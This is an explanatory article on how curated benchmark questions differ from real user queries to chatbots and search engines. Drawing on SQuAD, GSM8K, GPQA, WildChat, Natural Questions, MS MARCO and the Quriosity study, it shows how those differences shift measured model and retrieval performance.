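# How benchmark questions differ from what people ask chatbots, and what the difference does to measures of model capability

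## What benchmark questions and user queries are, and what ecological validity means

Developers and researchers compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, mostly by their scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, with a scoring rule. Most items are curated questions, written or picked to test a model by someone who already had the answer. People who open a chatbot usually ask because they want the answer, the essay or the working code, and such a request is called a natural query. Ceraolo, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024), in *Quriosity*, a collection of natural queries, call people who ask curated questions "testers" and people who ask natural queries "inquirers".

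Buyers, journalists and regulators often take a high benchmark score as a sign that a model will serve users well. How reliable that inference is depends on how benchmark questions differ from users' queries, and on whether models handle one kind better than the other.

### Three test items and how people made them

SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, tests reading. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it from paragraphs in 536 Wikipedia articles. They paid crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online, $9 an hour to write up to five questions on each paragraph. Workers could see the paragraph as they wrote, and had to highlight the shortest answer in it to each question. The instructions encouraged hard questions and told workers to avoid the paragraph's wording, and the site disabled copy and paste. For one paragraph, which explains that precipitation "falls under gravity",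 a worker asked "What causes precipitation to fall?" and highlighted "gravity". The worker therefore knew the answer, and probably had it before the question.

Two metrics compare the model's response with reference answers, which are stored correct answers. Exact match gives credit only if the response is identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the response is "monsoon trough". Both words in the response are in the reference (precision 1), but they are only two of its four words, not counting "the" (recall 0.5). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, about 0.67, while exact match is 0. People taking the test scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Their answers differed from the references mostly in how much of a phrase they included.

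GSM8K consists of 8,500 school word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, hired freelancers to write them, each with a worked solution. The freelancers could invent a problem or start from seed questions generated by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. In one problem printed in the paper, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 sodas each, two drink 4 each, and one drinks 5. The solver has to work out how many sodas are left. Only the final number is scored, so a model can get credit for a correct answer that it reached by bad reasoning.

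The answer a tester has stored for a question may be wrong, as it is for the soda problem. The reference answer is 11, but the guests drink 9 + 8 + 5 = 22 of the 36 sodas, which leaves 14. The worked solution mistakenly adds 3 to the number drunk. Cobbe and colleagues had other workers re-solve every problem, and they repaired or dropped the ones where the answers disagreed. When they checked a smaller subset again, 1.7% of the problems were still in dispute. Their checks did not catch the error in the soda problem, so a grader using its reference answer would mark a correct response as a failure.

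GPQA is at the other end of the difficulty scale. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote its 448 four-option multiple-choice questions, aiming for ones that a web search would not settle. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent over 30 minutes per question on average and got 34% right, where guessing gives 25%. Experts in the relevant field got 65%. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for one program that runs the test, includes a physics question that gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which of four energy differences would be large enough to tell the states apart. The model replies with a letter, and its score is the share of questions it answers correctly.

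One of GPQA's makers wrote in a post on an NYU site that experts earned almost $100 an hour, two other experts and three non-experts tried each question, and the whole set cost about $120,000. The post also reports that experts agreed with the question's writer 74% of the time, after discounting cases where a checking expert admitted a mistake, so up to about a quarter of the questions in the full set may be flawed.

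For that reason most testers use a smaller set, GPQA Diamond, with 198 items. An item qualified only if most non-experts got it wrong and either both checking experts agreed with the writer or one agreed and the other had made a demonstrable mistake. In October 2026 GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page, 96.3%. The NYU post warns that once a model's score passes the share of sound questions, further gains come from predicting the writers' mistakes. With scores this high, either Diamond contains few mistakes or the best models have become good at guessing them.

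These three benchmarks are scored in a fairly typical way. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

### What users type

Researchers study natural queries using query logs, which are records of what users typed into a search engine or chatbot. The companies that run the big chatbots rarely release their logs, so academic groups have collected their own. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two free chatbots online, running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Anyone could use them without an account after agreeing twice to the release of the conversation. Between April 2023 and May 2024, the researchers gathered about a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

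One WildChat user typed only "buying a car from a junkyard that hasnt ran since 1975", without asking a question. The user might want a fair price, a list of parts to check, or to hear that it's a bad idea. Another asked "is it wrong to feel depressed?" and then, in the same conversation, wanted code for a web page that splits a bill among a group of people. Zhao and colleagues found that such prompts are often not explicit enough for the chatbot to give users what they need in one reply, and about 41% of WildChat conversations have more than one exchange.

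A third request comes from *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a log of a million conversations from a website where visitors could chat with any of 25 models or compare two side by side. The paper gives "Can you explain gravity to a 10-year-old with a simple example" as an example of a demanding prompt. The word "gravity" is the complete answer to the SQuAD item, but here it is only the topic, and many different replies would do. The log stores the chatbot's reply but no reference answer, so to score a model on this request, a researcher needs people to grade the reply, or a model judge, which is a language model that grades in their place.

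Query logs have their own biases, and the two big ones show different patterns of use. In a sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, a classifier put 61.9% of opening prompts under writing help or creative writing and 6.7% under coding. Zheng and colleagues grouped prompts from 100,000 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M by similarity, and most concerned coding and software. The methods differ, but the gap is wide enough that the two sites probably drew different users. Zhao and colleagues, who collected WildChat, suspect that many of their users work in IT or came from a few Reddit communities, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they would not make under their own name. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that heavy users dominate WildChat compared with a random sample of logs from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, though it still rates WildChat as probably the best public dataset.

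Some prompts in chatbot logs are tests of the models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations as evaluation sessions, in which users probe and compare models. Zheng and colleagues, who compiled the dataset, noticed clusters of near-identical prompts that scripts may have submitted in bulk. Researchers therefore have to filter the logs before treating the prompts as natural queries.

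The best-known logs are also old by the standards of the field. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) lists newer ones, including WildChat-4.8M, which runs to July 2025, and a set of 140,000 model comparisons that Chatbot Arena, the comparison site behind LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected between April and July 2025. But the number of daily conversations in WildChat-4.8M is so erratic towards the end that the analysis in *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) leaves out everything from September 2024 on. For *ShareChat*, Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok had made public through share links, up to October 2025. This dataset shows how people use the commercial products, but only in conversations they were willing to share.

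### Six levels of demand

Comparing a million user requests with a benchmark requires a way to sort both. A simple way is to separate open-ended questions, which have several acceptable answers with different meanings, from closed ones, which have a single right answer. A finer way is Bloom's taxonomy, a scale from education research that sorts questions by what the person answering has to do. Ceraolo and colleagues use its 2001 version, which has six levels. The Everest example below is theirs, the gravity request is from LMSYS-Chat-1M, and the rest are WildChat prompts, some shortened.

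| Level | What the question demands | Example query |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remember | Recall a fact | How high is Mount Everest? |
| Understand | Explain an idea | Explain gravity to a 10-year-old |
| Apply | Use a known method on a given case | Write the circle (x+4)² + (y−9)² = 144 in general form |
| Analyse | Take a situation apart to see how it works | Why is a posted invoice missing from the revenue report? |
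| Evaluate | Judge something against a standard | Is it wrong to feel depressed? |
| Create | Produce something new | Write a web page that splits a bill among a group |

None of these queries came with a label, and a reader could reasonably move some of them up or down a level. The depressed user, for example, may be asking for a judgement or for comfort. The levels don't measure difficulty. Any current chatbot can write a limerick about a cat, which belongs under "create", while most educated people would get the GPQA physics item wrong, even though it mostly requires applying a known formula.

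### Ecological validity, construct validity and contamination

Ecological validity is how far test results hold in the real setting the tester wants to know about. The term comes from psychology. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science (OECS) applies it to a study's physical setting, what participants see or hear, and how they respond. *Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (de Vries, Bahdanau and Manning, 2020) applies it to benchmarks for language systems and treats it as a special case of external validity, which is whether a finding holds anywhere outside the study that produced it. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) follows the psychologist Mark Schmuckler and distinguishes three ways a test of a language model can match the model's use: content, task and context.

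Content is what someone asks. De Vries and colleagues cite VQA, a benchmark of questions about photographs. The needs of blind people partly inspired it, but sighted crowdworkers wrote the questions and were told to stump a "smart robot". A blind person would instead ask what a label says because they want to know.

The task is what the model must do. On GPQA, the model picks one of four options. A physicist with the same problem at work has no list of options and will want to see the derivation, so a test can match real use in content but not in task.

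Context is the setting of the exchange. Testers usually send items through an API, the channel programmers use to reach a model, while most people use a website or an app. Wang and colleagues tested identical items both ways and found that accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a construct as a quantity that can't be measured directly, the way a person's height can. Mathematical reasoning is an example. Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is exact match on the answer. Construct validity concerns how well the metric reflects the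 phenomenon. Some of the evidence for it is statistical. Scores should correlate more strongly with scores on other tests of the same ability than with scores on tests of different abilities.

A benchmark can have construct validity without ecological validity, or the reverse, although Bean and colleagues count ecological validity among the things to check when judging construct validity. GSM8K could be an excellent measure of multi-step reasoning and still be a poor guide to how well a chatbot helps a parent with a child's homework, where the question may be half-copied and the child needs a hint rather than the answer. A random sample of WildChat requests, carefully graded, would closely match how people use that site, but the score would combine writing, coding, tact and general knowledge, so nobody could tell which ability it measured. Someone claiming that a model reasons well therefore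 needs evidence of construct validity, while someone claiming that it will help their customers needs evidence of ecological validity.

Contamination is a different fault, which occurs when a model has been trained on the test items, or close paraphrases of them, so that its score partly reflects memory. Realistic questions are also vulnerable, because developers can train on a public query log as easily as on a public exam. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on WildChat themselves. They also held back 14,743 conversations from the release for a separate benchmark, WildBench. Benchmark questions can also end up in query logs. Zheng and colleagues warn that LMSYS-Chat-1M may contain questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, presumably because visitors pasted them in.

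### What the mix of questions does to a score

Some arithmetic makes it possible to say how much of the distance between a test score and performance in use comes from what. Sort all questions into types, and number the types with k. Let bₖ be the share of type k in the benchmark and aₖ the model's accuracy on that type there. Let uₖ be the share of type k in use, and a′ₖ the accuracy when users ask such questions in their own way. For open-ended requests, "accuracy" has to mean the share of replies that a grader accepts. Then:

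Benchmark score = Σ bₖaₖ

Performance in use = Σ uₖa′ₖ

Subtract the lower line from the upper, then add and subtract Σ uₖaₖ, and the difference splits in two:

Difference = Σ (bₖ − uₖ)aₖ + Σ uₖ(aₖ − a′ₖ)

The sum containing (bₖ − uₖ) is the mix effect, which arises because the test has question types in the wrong proportions. The sum containing (aₖ − a′ₖ) is the asking effect, which arises because the model's accuracy on the same type of question differs when a user asks it, with typos, missing details or a different interface. Contamination is also part of the asking effect, since it raises aₖ but barely changes a′ₖ.

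Suppose a test's questions are 90% closed and 10% open, while users' questions are 20% closed and 80% open. Suppose also, for now, that the way users ask makes no difference, so the asking effect is zero.

| | Closed questions | Open questions | Score on the test | Performance in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model A | 95 | 60 | 91.5 | 67 |
| Model B | 85 | 75 | 84 | 77 |

Model A's test score is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5, and its performance in use is 0.2 × 95 + 0.8 × 60 = 67. A leads B by 7.5 points on the test and trails by 10 in use, though neither model has changed. A scores higher than B only when closed questions make up more than 60% of the mix. Going from the test mix to the mix in use lowers A's score by 24.5 points and B's by only 7, because B's scores on the two question types are closer together.

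If users' sloppier wording lowers model A's score by 10 points on closed questions and 5 on open ones, the asking effect is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6 points, and A's performance in use drops from 67 to 61. A researcher who corrected the test's proportions but kept its tidy wording would still overrate A by 6 points.

The flip could happen only because each model was better at some type of question. If A beats B on every type, A's average is higher under any mix, because A's score is higher in every term of the sum. So a benchmark with badly wrong proportions can still rank models correctly if the better ones are better on every type, although the scores themselves will be wrong. This holds only for differences in the mix of types. A model can still lose its lead in use if it handles sloppy wording worse than its rivals.

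In real data, the split between the effects depends on how finely one sorts the questions. If "closed" covers both trivia and arithmetic, and the test leans toward trivia while users mostly ask about arithmetic, the formula counts the resulting difference as an asking effect, although the real cause is the wrong mix of trivia and arithmetic within "closed". The value of uₖ also depends on whether one counts conversations or people. In a log dominated by heavy users, the share of conversations about fiction can be very different from the share of people who ever ask for fiction.

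The problem is worse when the test omits a type, because there is no aₖ to reweight. Suppose the test had no open questions. Model A would score 95, but if 80% of use consists of open requests, its score in use could be anywhere from 19, if it failed all of them, to 99, if it satisfied every one. Reweighting the closed items can't narrow that range, so someone has to collect open requests and grade the replies.

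## SQuAD and Google search queries

In 2019, three researchers at Google compared two ways of finding the right passage in Wikipedia. One did better on questions that people had typed into search engines, while the other did better on questions whose writers already knew the answer. This is an early, well-documented case of a ranking that depends on who asked the questions. Much of the difference comes from how SQuAD's makers collected their questions.

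### Questions written from a paragraph

Rajpurkar and colleagues drew 536 articles at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles with the highest PageRank, a score based on links between pages. They dropped paragraphs shorter than 500 characters, which left 23,215. Crowdworkers had about four minutes to read each paragraph and write their questions, and they produced 107,785 questions. Other workers then supplied more reference answers for part of the set.

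People who have just read a sentence tend to reuse its words when they write a question about it. One SQuAD paragraph contains the sentence "Students thronged to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak", and a worker wrote the question "Who went to Wittenberg to hear Luther speak?" The worker followed the instruction to avoid the paragraph's wording by changing "thronged" to "went", but kept the last six words. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 questions by hand, every one differed from its answer sentence in vocabulary or grammar, and a third of them replaced a key word with a synonym. But "Wittenberg" and "Luther" have no synonyms, and rare names like these are the most useful words for a keyword search.

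All of SQuAD's questions are also at the "remember" level, the lowest in Bloom's taxonomy, according to an earlier analysis cited in *FOLLOWUPQG* (Meng, Cao and colleagues, 2023).

### Unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0

In the first version of SQuAD, the paragraph always contained the answer, so a program could pick the phrase that looked most likely without checking that it answered the question. By 2018 the best systems had passed the human exact-match score. In response, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added 53,775 questions that the paragraphs could not answer, which they describe in *Know What You Don't Know*. The workers who wrote these questions had to refer to things in the paragraph and make sure that it contained a plausible wrong answer. For example, one paragraph on American conservation law mentions an unnamed 1937 whaling treaty and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act. A worker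 asked "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" A system should give no answer, but it could wrongly pick the Act.

The best system tested scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1 but only 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0, where people scored 89.5 and a program that never answered would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both people and systems, were the plausible but incorrect answers in the passage. The researchers also inspected 100 questions labeled unanswerable and found that 7 had an answer.

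SQuAD 2.0 tests whether a system can admit that it has no answer, which is useful because an invented answer is worse than none. But the workers who wrote the questions could still see the paragraph, and now they were also trying to fool the system. People who ask a search engine a question that a page can't answer usually do so because they don't know what is on the page.

### Queries typed into Google

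In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019) reversed the order, so the question came before the page. They started with queries of eight words or more that several people had typed into Google within a short time. They used grammatical rules to pick out the queries that looked like questions, such as those that began with "who" followed by a verb. They then searched Google for each one and kept it if a Wikipedia page appeared in the top five results.

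About 50 annotators then spent an average of 80 seconds on each question. They first read the question without seeing the Wikipedia page, and rejected it if it was ambiguous, incomprehensible, opinion-seeking or based on a false assumption. Otherwise, they looked on the page for a long answer, usually a paragraph, and then for a short answer inside it. For the query "can you make and receive calls in airplane mode", the long answer is a paragraph explaining what airplane mode switches off, and the short answer is "no".

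The public release has 307,373 questions for training and 7,830 for development, and the researchers kept back another 7,842 for testing. Annotators rejected 14% of the training questions as bad and found no answer on the page for another 37%, so just over half of the training questions have no answer. Kwiatkowski and colleagues left them in because deciding whether to answer is part of the task. They argue that this decision is harder than in SQuAD 2.0, where a system can spot the questions written to be unanswerable "with little reasoning".

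The unanswered queries differ from those in SQuAD 2.0. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) reports that, in a sample of 100, 20 were not questions ("all I want for christmas is you mariah carey tour") and 4 were vague. Others are sensible. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) has a separate category for queries that went unanswered only because the answer was elsewhere on the web.

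People often disagree about what answers a real query. Four of the researchers accepted 90% of the 139 long answers they checked and 84% of short answers, but they called 31% of the long answers "correct (but debatable)". For "who was the first person to see earth from space", the annotator had chosen a passage on Yuri Gagarin, and the researchers noted that his capsule might not have had a window. When 25 people annotated the same questions, the most common long answer made up 83% of long answers, while the most common short answer made up only 64% of short answers. The question of where blood goes after the right ventricle received 11 different correct short answers, from "lungs" to a description of the valve and arteries on the way.

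Kwiatkowski and colleagues therefore scored systems against five annotators' answers. If at least two of the five had found an answer, the system had to give one that matched any of theirs, and otherwise it had to give none. Under this rule, a single annotator scored 73.4 F1 on long answers and 57.5 on short ones. Pooling 20 annotators' answers raised the scores to 87.2 and 75.7.

DocumentQA had scored 81.0 F1 on the first SQuAD and 62.3 on SQuAD 2.0, but it scored 35.1 on the short answers of Natural Questions. This drop does not isolate the effect of moving from testers' questions to users' questions, because too much else changed. The system had to search a whole page instead of one paragraph, F1 no longer gave credit for partly matching an answer, and even a person working alone scored under 60. Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019), in *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, gave three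 reasons to expect the new set to be harder: the askers wanted the answer, they had not seen the document, and the documents were longer. Only the first two concern the asker. Separating these causes requires running the same systems on the same text and changing only the questions.

### Keyword search against learned retrieval

Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019) came close to that in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*. They took questions from five existing sets and discarded any accompanying paragraphs. A system had to find its own evidence in all of English Wikipedia, which they had split into just over 13 million blocks, and then extract an answer. They scored the answers by exact match.

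The standard way to find the right block was BM25, a formula for keyword search. BM25 scores each block by the words the block shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words and adjusting for the block's length. It needs no training, but it cannot connect different words with the same meaning. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?", whose answer is in a passage that uses "villain" instead of "bad guy".

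The alternative was learned retrieval. A neural network turns the question into a list of 128 numbers, h_q, and turns each block into another such list, h_b. The block's score is the inner product of the two:

S(q, b) = h_q · h_b

Multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the results gives the score. Training adjusts the network so that a question scores highly with blocks that answer it, even blocks that share few words with it.

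Lee and colleagues first trained the network to pick out the Wikipedia passage that a given sentence came from. In 90% of cases they removed the sentence from the passage, so that the network couldn't just look for the same words. When they removed it every time, accuracy on Natural Questions fell by almost 10 points, because the network never learned that shared words are useful. When they never removed it, accuracy fell by 6 points and the results were nearly identical to BM25's.

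The systems in this table used the same kind of program to extract the answer, so their scores differ mainly because of retrieval. Each score is the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Question set | Where the questions came from | What the writer had | BM25 | Learned retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | Google queries | Neither answer nor passage | 26.5 | 33.3 |
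| WebQuestions | Google's suggested searches | Neither answer nor passage | 17.7 | 36.4 |
| CuratedTrec | Mostly logs of older search engines | Neither answer nor passage | 21.3 | 30.1 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia websites | The answer | 47.1 | 45.0 |
| SQuAD | Crowdworkers | The answer and the passage | 33.2 | 20.2 |

Learned retrieval beat keyword search by about 7 to 19 points on the three question sets whose askers did not know the answer, and trailed it by 2 and 13 points on the other two. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the hints people put in a question when they know the answer. One of their SQuAD examples ends "what other AAA Auto Club chose to simplify the divide?" Few people would type that into Google, but it contains many words that a keyword search can match.

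Individual errors fit this account. For "what is the new orleans saints symbol called", BM25 returned a passage about the owner of a stadium, in which the team "became a symbol for that community". Learned retrieval found a passage on the team's logo, a fleur-de-lis. But learned retrieval represents each block as a list of 128 numbers, which can't hold every detail. When someone asked for the publication date of one particular *Diary of a Wimpy Kid* book, it returned a 2007 date for the series, while BM25 matched the exact title and got the date right.

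BM25's 13-point lead on SQuAD probably overstates the effect of how the workers wrote their questions. On SQuAD questions that Lee and colleagues held back from the training set, BM25 led by only 1.6 points. They attribute the difference to the dataset's being drawn from only 536 articles. They chose the held-back questions at random, so most were probably about articles the network had trained on. The test questions were about other articles, and the network did much worse on them.

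The result for TriviaQA did not last. A year later Karpukhin and colleagues built a better learned retriever, trained on pairs of questions and passages, and measured how often one of its top 20 passages contained the answer. It beat BM25 by 78.4% to 59.1% on Natural Questions and by 79.4% to 66.9% on TriviaQA. BM25 stayed ahead only on SQuAD, by 68.8% to 63.2%. Keyword search may therefore do better when question writers can see the passage, but their knowing the answer is not enough to give it the lead.

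That leaves only SQuAD to support the argument, and SQuAD is unusual because its questions share many words with their passages and the passages come from few articles. Karpukhin and colleagues suspected that both features affected the results. The small number of articles is probably not the whole explanation, because the retriever's score on SQuAD dropped to 51.6% when they trained it on the other four datasets, with none of SQuAD's narrow material.

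Two later experiments suggest that BM25 does well on SQuAD because the questions share words with the passages. The system in *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (2021) includes a component trained to imitate BM25. With that component, its top 100 passages included an answer for more SQuAD questions than those of the best earlier learned retriever, by 13.6 percentage points. *Hyperlink-induced Pre-training for Passage Retrieval in Open-domain Question Answering* (2022) sorts the queries in Natural Questions by how many words they share with the passage. Before any training on those queries, the paper's learned retriever lost to BM25 only in the group with the most overlap. People had typed all of these queries into Google, so the difference came from the wording rather than the motive for asking.

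Like models A and B in the previous section, each method is better at one type of question, so the mix of questions determines which scores higher overall. A developer who picked a method by its SQuAD score in 2019 would have chosen keyword search and lost about 7 points on Google queries.

The same worry has returned now that language models write test questions from documents. *Does Document Structure Help Dense Retrieval?* (2026) checks for copied wording with BM25, a keyword search method. If BM25 seldom ranks a correct passage first, the model that wrote the questions can't have copied much from the text.

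### What the search datasets leave out

Natural Questions contains real queries, but they aren't a representative sample of what people search for. Its eight-word minimum excludes a large share of queries. *How Deep is your Learning* (2021) reports that queries in another search dataset, MS MARCO, average 5.8 words, and notes that even those are longer than typical web queries. Natural Questions also requires that several people typed the same query, which excludes personal problems described in detail. Its grammatical rules exclude most questions that begin with "how to". The WildChat user's "is it wrong to feel depressed?" would have been too short, and an annotator would probably have rejected it as opinion-seeking anyway.

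Lee and colleagues cut the set further by keeping only questions with a short answer of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words), which left 87,925 of the 307,373 training questions, or 29%. So the 2019 reversal is between two kinds of closed question. Neither set included requests for advice, an explanation or a piece of writing.

Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) built *MS MARCO* from about a million questions sampled from the logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing. They used a classifier to remove queries that were not looking for a specific answer. The questions appear as users typed them, as in "will I qualify for osap if i'm new in Canada". For each question, paid editors saw around ten passages that Bing had retrieved and either wrote an answer from them or marked the question as unanswerable.

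MS MARCO's full question-answering set includes the unanswerable questions, but the dataset is best known as a test of ranking, in which a system has to put the passage the editor used near the top of a list. The ranking test leaves out questions without such a passage because they can't be scored. Gupta and MacAvaney (2022), in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO*, found that this removes 38% of the training queries and 45% of the development queries.

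Most of the discarded queries were sound. Gupta and MacAvaney read 150 of them and found only 4 ill-formed. They then took 50 good ones and searched MS MARCO's own passages with four other systems. Each system found an answer in its top ten for between 56% and 68% of the queries, and all four failed on only 15. For the other 35, Bing had failed to retrieve the right passage, so the benchmark dropped the query. Editors had found no answer for 47% of queries that called for a description but only 28% of those that called for a place, so the ranking test has too many easy "where" questions.

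To estimate the effect on scores, Gupta and MacAvaney made the filter stricter. For each query, a system earns 1 for ranking the right passage first, 1/2 for ranking it second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth. With all 55,542 surviving queries, BM25 averaged 0.187 and monoT5, a neural ranker, 0.365. With only the 8,192 queries whose answer had been first on the editor's list, the averages fell to 0.174 and 0.332, although one might expect these queries to be easier. The four systems stayed in the same order at every level of strictness, but Gupta and MacAvaney point out that their scores were too far apart for a modest distortion to reorder them.

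### Rewording questions to sound natural

Search logs supply questions that people really asked, but some researchers have tried the easier approach of rewording test questions. *Would You Ask it that Way?* (Linjordet and Balog, 2022) does this for systems that answer from a knowledge graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. Such a system translates a question into a formal database query. Test makers often work in the opposite direction. A program generates the query, a template turns it into stilted English, and in some test sets crowdworkers then make the wording more natural.

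Linjordet and Balog took 250 questions from each of three such sets and asked crowdworkers to write more natural versions. Other workers then voted on the best wording, with the original among the options, and chose a new version for 541 of the 750 questions. For example, "List the territory of romanian war of independence ?" became "What territory was involved in the Romanian War of Independence?" A system that had answered the original perfectly failed completely on the rewrite.

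They tested seven systems on two of the sets. On DBNQA, which consists of questions filled in from templates, the best system produced the correct formal query for 16.6% of the original questions and 3.6% of the reworded ones. On GrailQA, where people had already paraphrased the templates once, the two systems fell from 45.2% to 37.2% and from 29.6% to 20.8%. The first system's drop was not statistically significant, but its drop in F1 was. The better system on GrailQA kept its lead after the rewording. On DBNQA, the runner-up had scored 12.1% on the original questions but tied with the best system at 3.6% on the reworded ones.

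Some of these failures occurred because the rewriting changed what the question asked. In one case, a question about which past members of the group Labelle had sung a particular song became "What song is Patti LaBelle famous for?", which has a different answer. Linjordet and Balog don't count how often this happened. The systems had also trained on questions in the original style, so any change of style might have hurt their performance, whether or not it made the questions more natural. The much larger fall on the template-made set suggests that the systems had learned the templates.

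A question can sound natural without resembling anything a user would type. In *Mintaka* (Sen, Aji and Saffari, 2022), crowdworkers ranked questions from five datasets by naturalness. They ranked questions that other crowdworkers had made up freely, without a passage to read, above those from real search logs. Sen and colleagues suggest that the search queries ranked lower because of their grammar, as in "when did miami dolphins win super bowl?" Linjordet and Balog had asked their workers for a "better, more natural and correct version" of each question, and the word "correct" may have led them to write questions less like real searches.

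## Quriosity: 13,500 natural questions compared with six test sets

People put natural questions to forums and chatbots as well as search engines, and few of the forum and chatbot questions look like the search query "what is the new orleans saints symbol called". Ceraolo and colleagues collected all three kinds for Quriosity and compared them with questions from six benchmarks. The first version of their paper appeared in May 2024 and the fourth in November 2025, but many of the questions are much older, including one about whether Facebook will shut down by the end of 2016.

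### Two samples of questions

Quriosity has 13,500 questions, with 4,500 each from search engines, a forum and chatbots. Half of the search queries come from Natural Questions and half from MS MARCO. The forum questions come from Quora, a site where people answer each other's questions. Half of the chatbot queries come from WildChat and half from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share.

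The comparison set has 500 questions from each of six benchmarks: SQuAD, GSM8K, GPQA, ARC (multiple-choice science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that can prompt a model to repeat popular falsehoods) and MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU).

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labeled each question as having a unique answer or several valid ones (an open question), and assigned it to one of Bloom's six levels. Its instructions defined a question as open if the answer depends on who is answering, if it sets a creative task that people could do in different ways, or if nobody knows the right answer. A larger model, GPT-4 Turbo, labeled whether each question was about cause and effect.

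The table gives each label's share of the questions, in percent.

| | Six test sets | Quriosity | Search engines | Quora | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open-ended | 30 | 68 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Causal | 23 | 42 | 22 | 59 | 46 |
| Remember | 30.51 | 36.82 | 76.49 | 19.42 | 14.52 |
| Understand | 7.47 | 13.47 | 13.82 | 15.27 | 11.32 |
| Apply | 36.41 | 13.54 | 4.07 | 18.73 | 17.81 |
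| Analyse | 13.90 | 8.82 | 3.40 | 13.00 | 10.05 |
| Evaluate | 11.54 | 13.74 | 1.87 | 31.27 | 8.09 |
| Create | 0.17 | 13.62 | 0.36 | 2.31 | 38.20 |

### Open-ended questions

Ceraolo and colleagues write that natural questions are "38% more open-ended" than curated ones, by which they mean 38 percentage points. The open-ended share is 68% among natural questions, more than double the roughly 30% in the tests. Someone who took the phrase literally would put the natural share at about 41%.

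The labels contain a fair number of errors. GPT-4o-mini scored an F1 of 79% on 150 questions that people had also labeled. That score is probably a little high, because the researchers raised it from 71% by rewriting the instructions several times to bring the model closer to people's labels, and they report no check on fresh questions for this label.

Random errors would make the gap look smaller, though. Suppose the model mislabels one question in five, equally often in both directions and in both sets. If its labels gave shares of 30% and 68%, the true shares would be about 16% and 80%, a gap of 64 points. Errors could have created the gap only if they differ between the two sets, for example if chatty wording makes the model more likely to label a question as open.

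The 30% figure for test questions looks too high. All six benchmarks have reference answers, yet GPT-4o-mini labeled almost 900 of the 3,000 items as having several valid answers. TruthfulQA accepts more than one correct answer to many of its questions, and a multiple-choice question can look open-ended without its options. Mislabeling probably accounts for some of the rest.

The paper doesn't give the share of open questions for each channel, and search queries are mostly requests for facts. If a quarter of the search queries were open, an average of 89% of the Quora and chatbot questions would have to be open for the overall share to be 68%. The share of open requests that chatbots receive may therefore be well above 68%.

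### Whether natural questions are more complex

Ceraolo and colleagues also conclude that natural questions more often require advanced skills such as evaluating and creating. The table supports this for those two levels. But "apply" is also well above recall, and 36% of test questions are at that level, compared with 14% of natural questions. The next table gives the percentage of questions at or above each level.

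| At or above | Six test sets | Quriosity | Search engines | Quora | Chatbots |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Understand | 69.5 | 63.2 | 23.5 | 80.6 | 85.5 |
| Apply | 62.0 | 49.7 | 9.7 | 65.3 | 74.2 |
| Analyse | 25.6 | 36.2 | 5.6 | 46.6 | 56.3 |
| Evaluate | 11.7 | 27.4 | 2.2 | 33.6 | 46.3 |
| Create | 0.2 | 13.6 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 38.2 |

Quriosity has a larger share of questions at both ends of the complexity scale, while the test sets have more in the middle, presumably because GSM8K and much of the science material require a known method. Natural questions are therefore more complex if "complex" means "analyse" or above (36.2% against 25.6%), but less complex if it means "apply" or above (49.7% against 62.0%).

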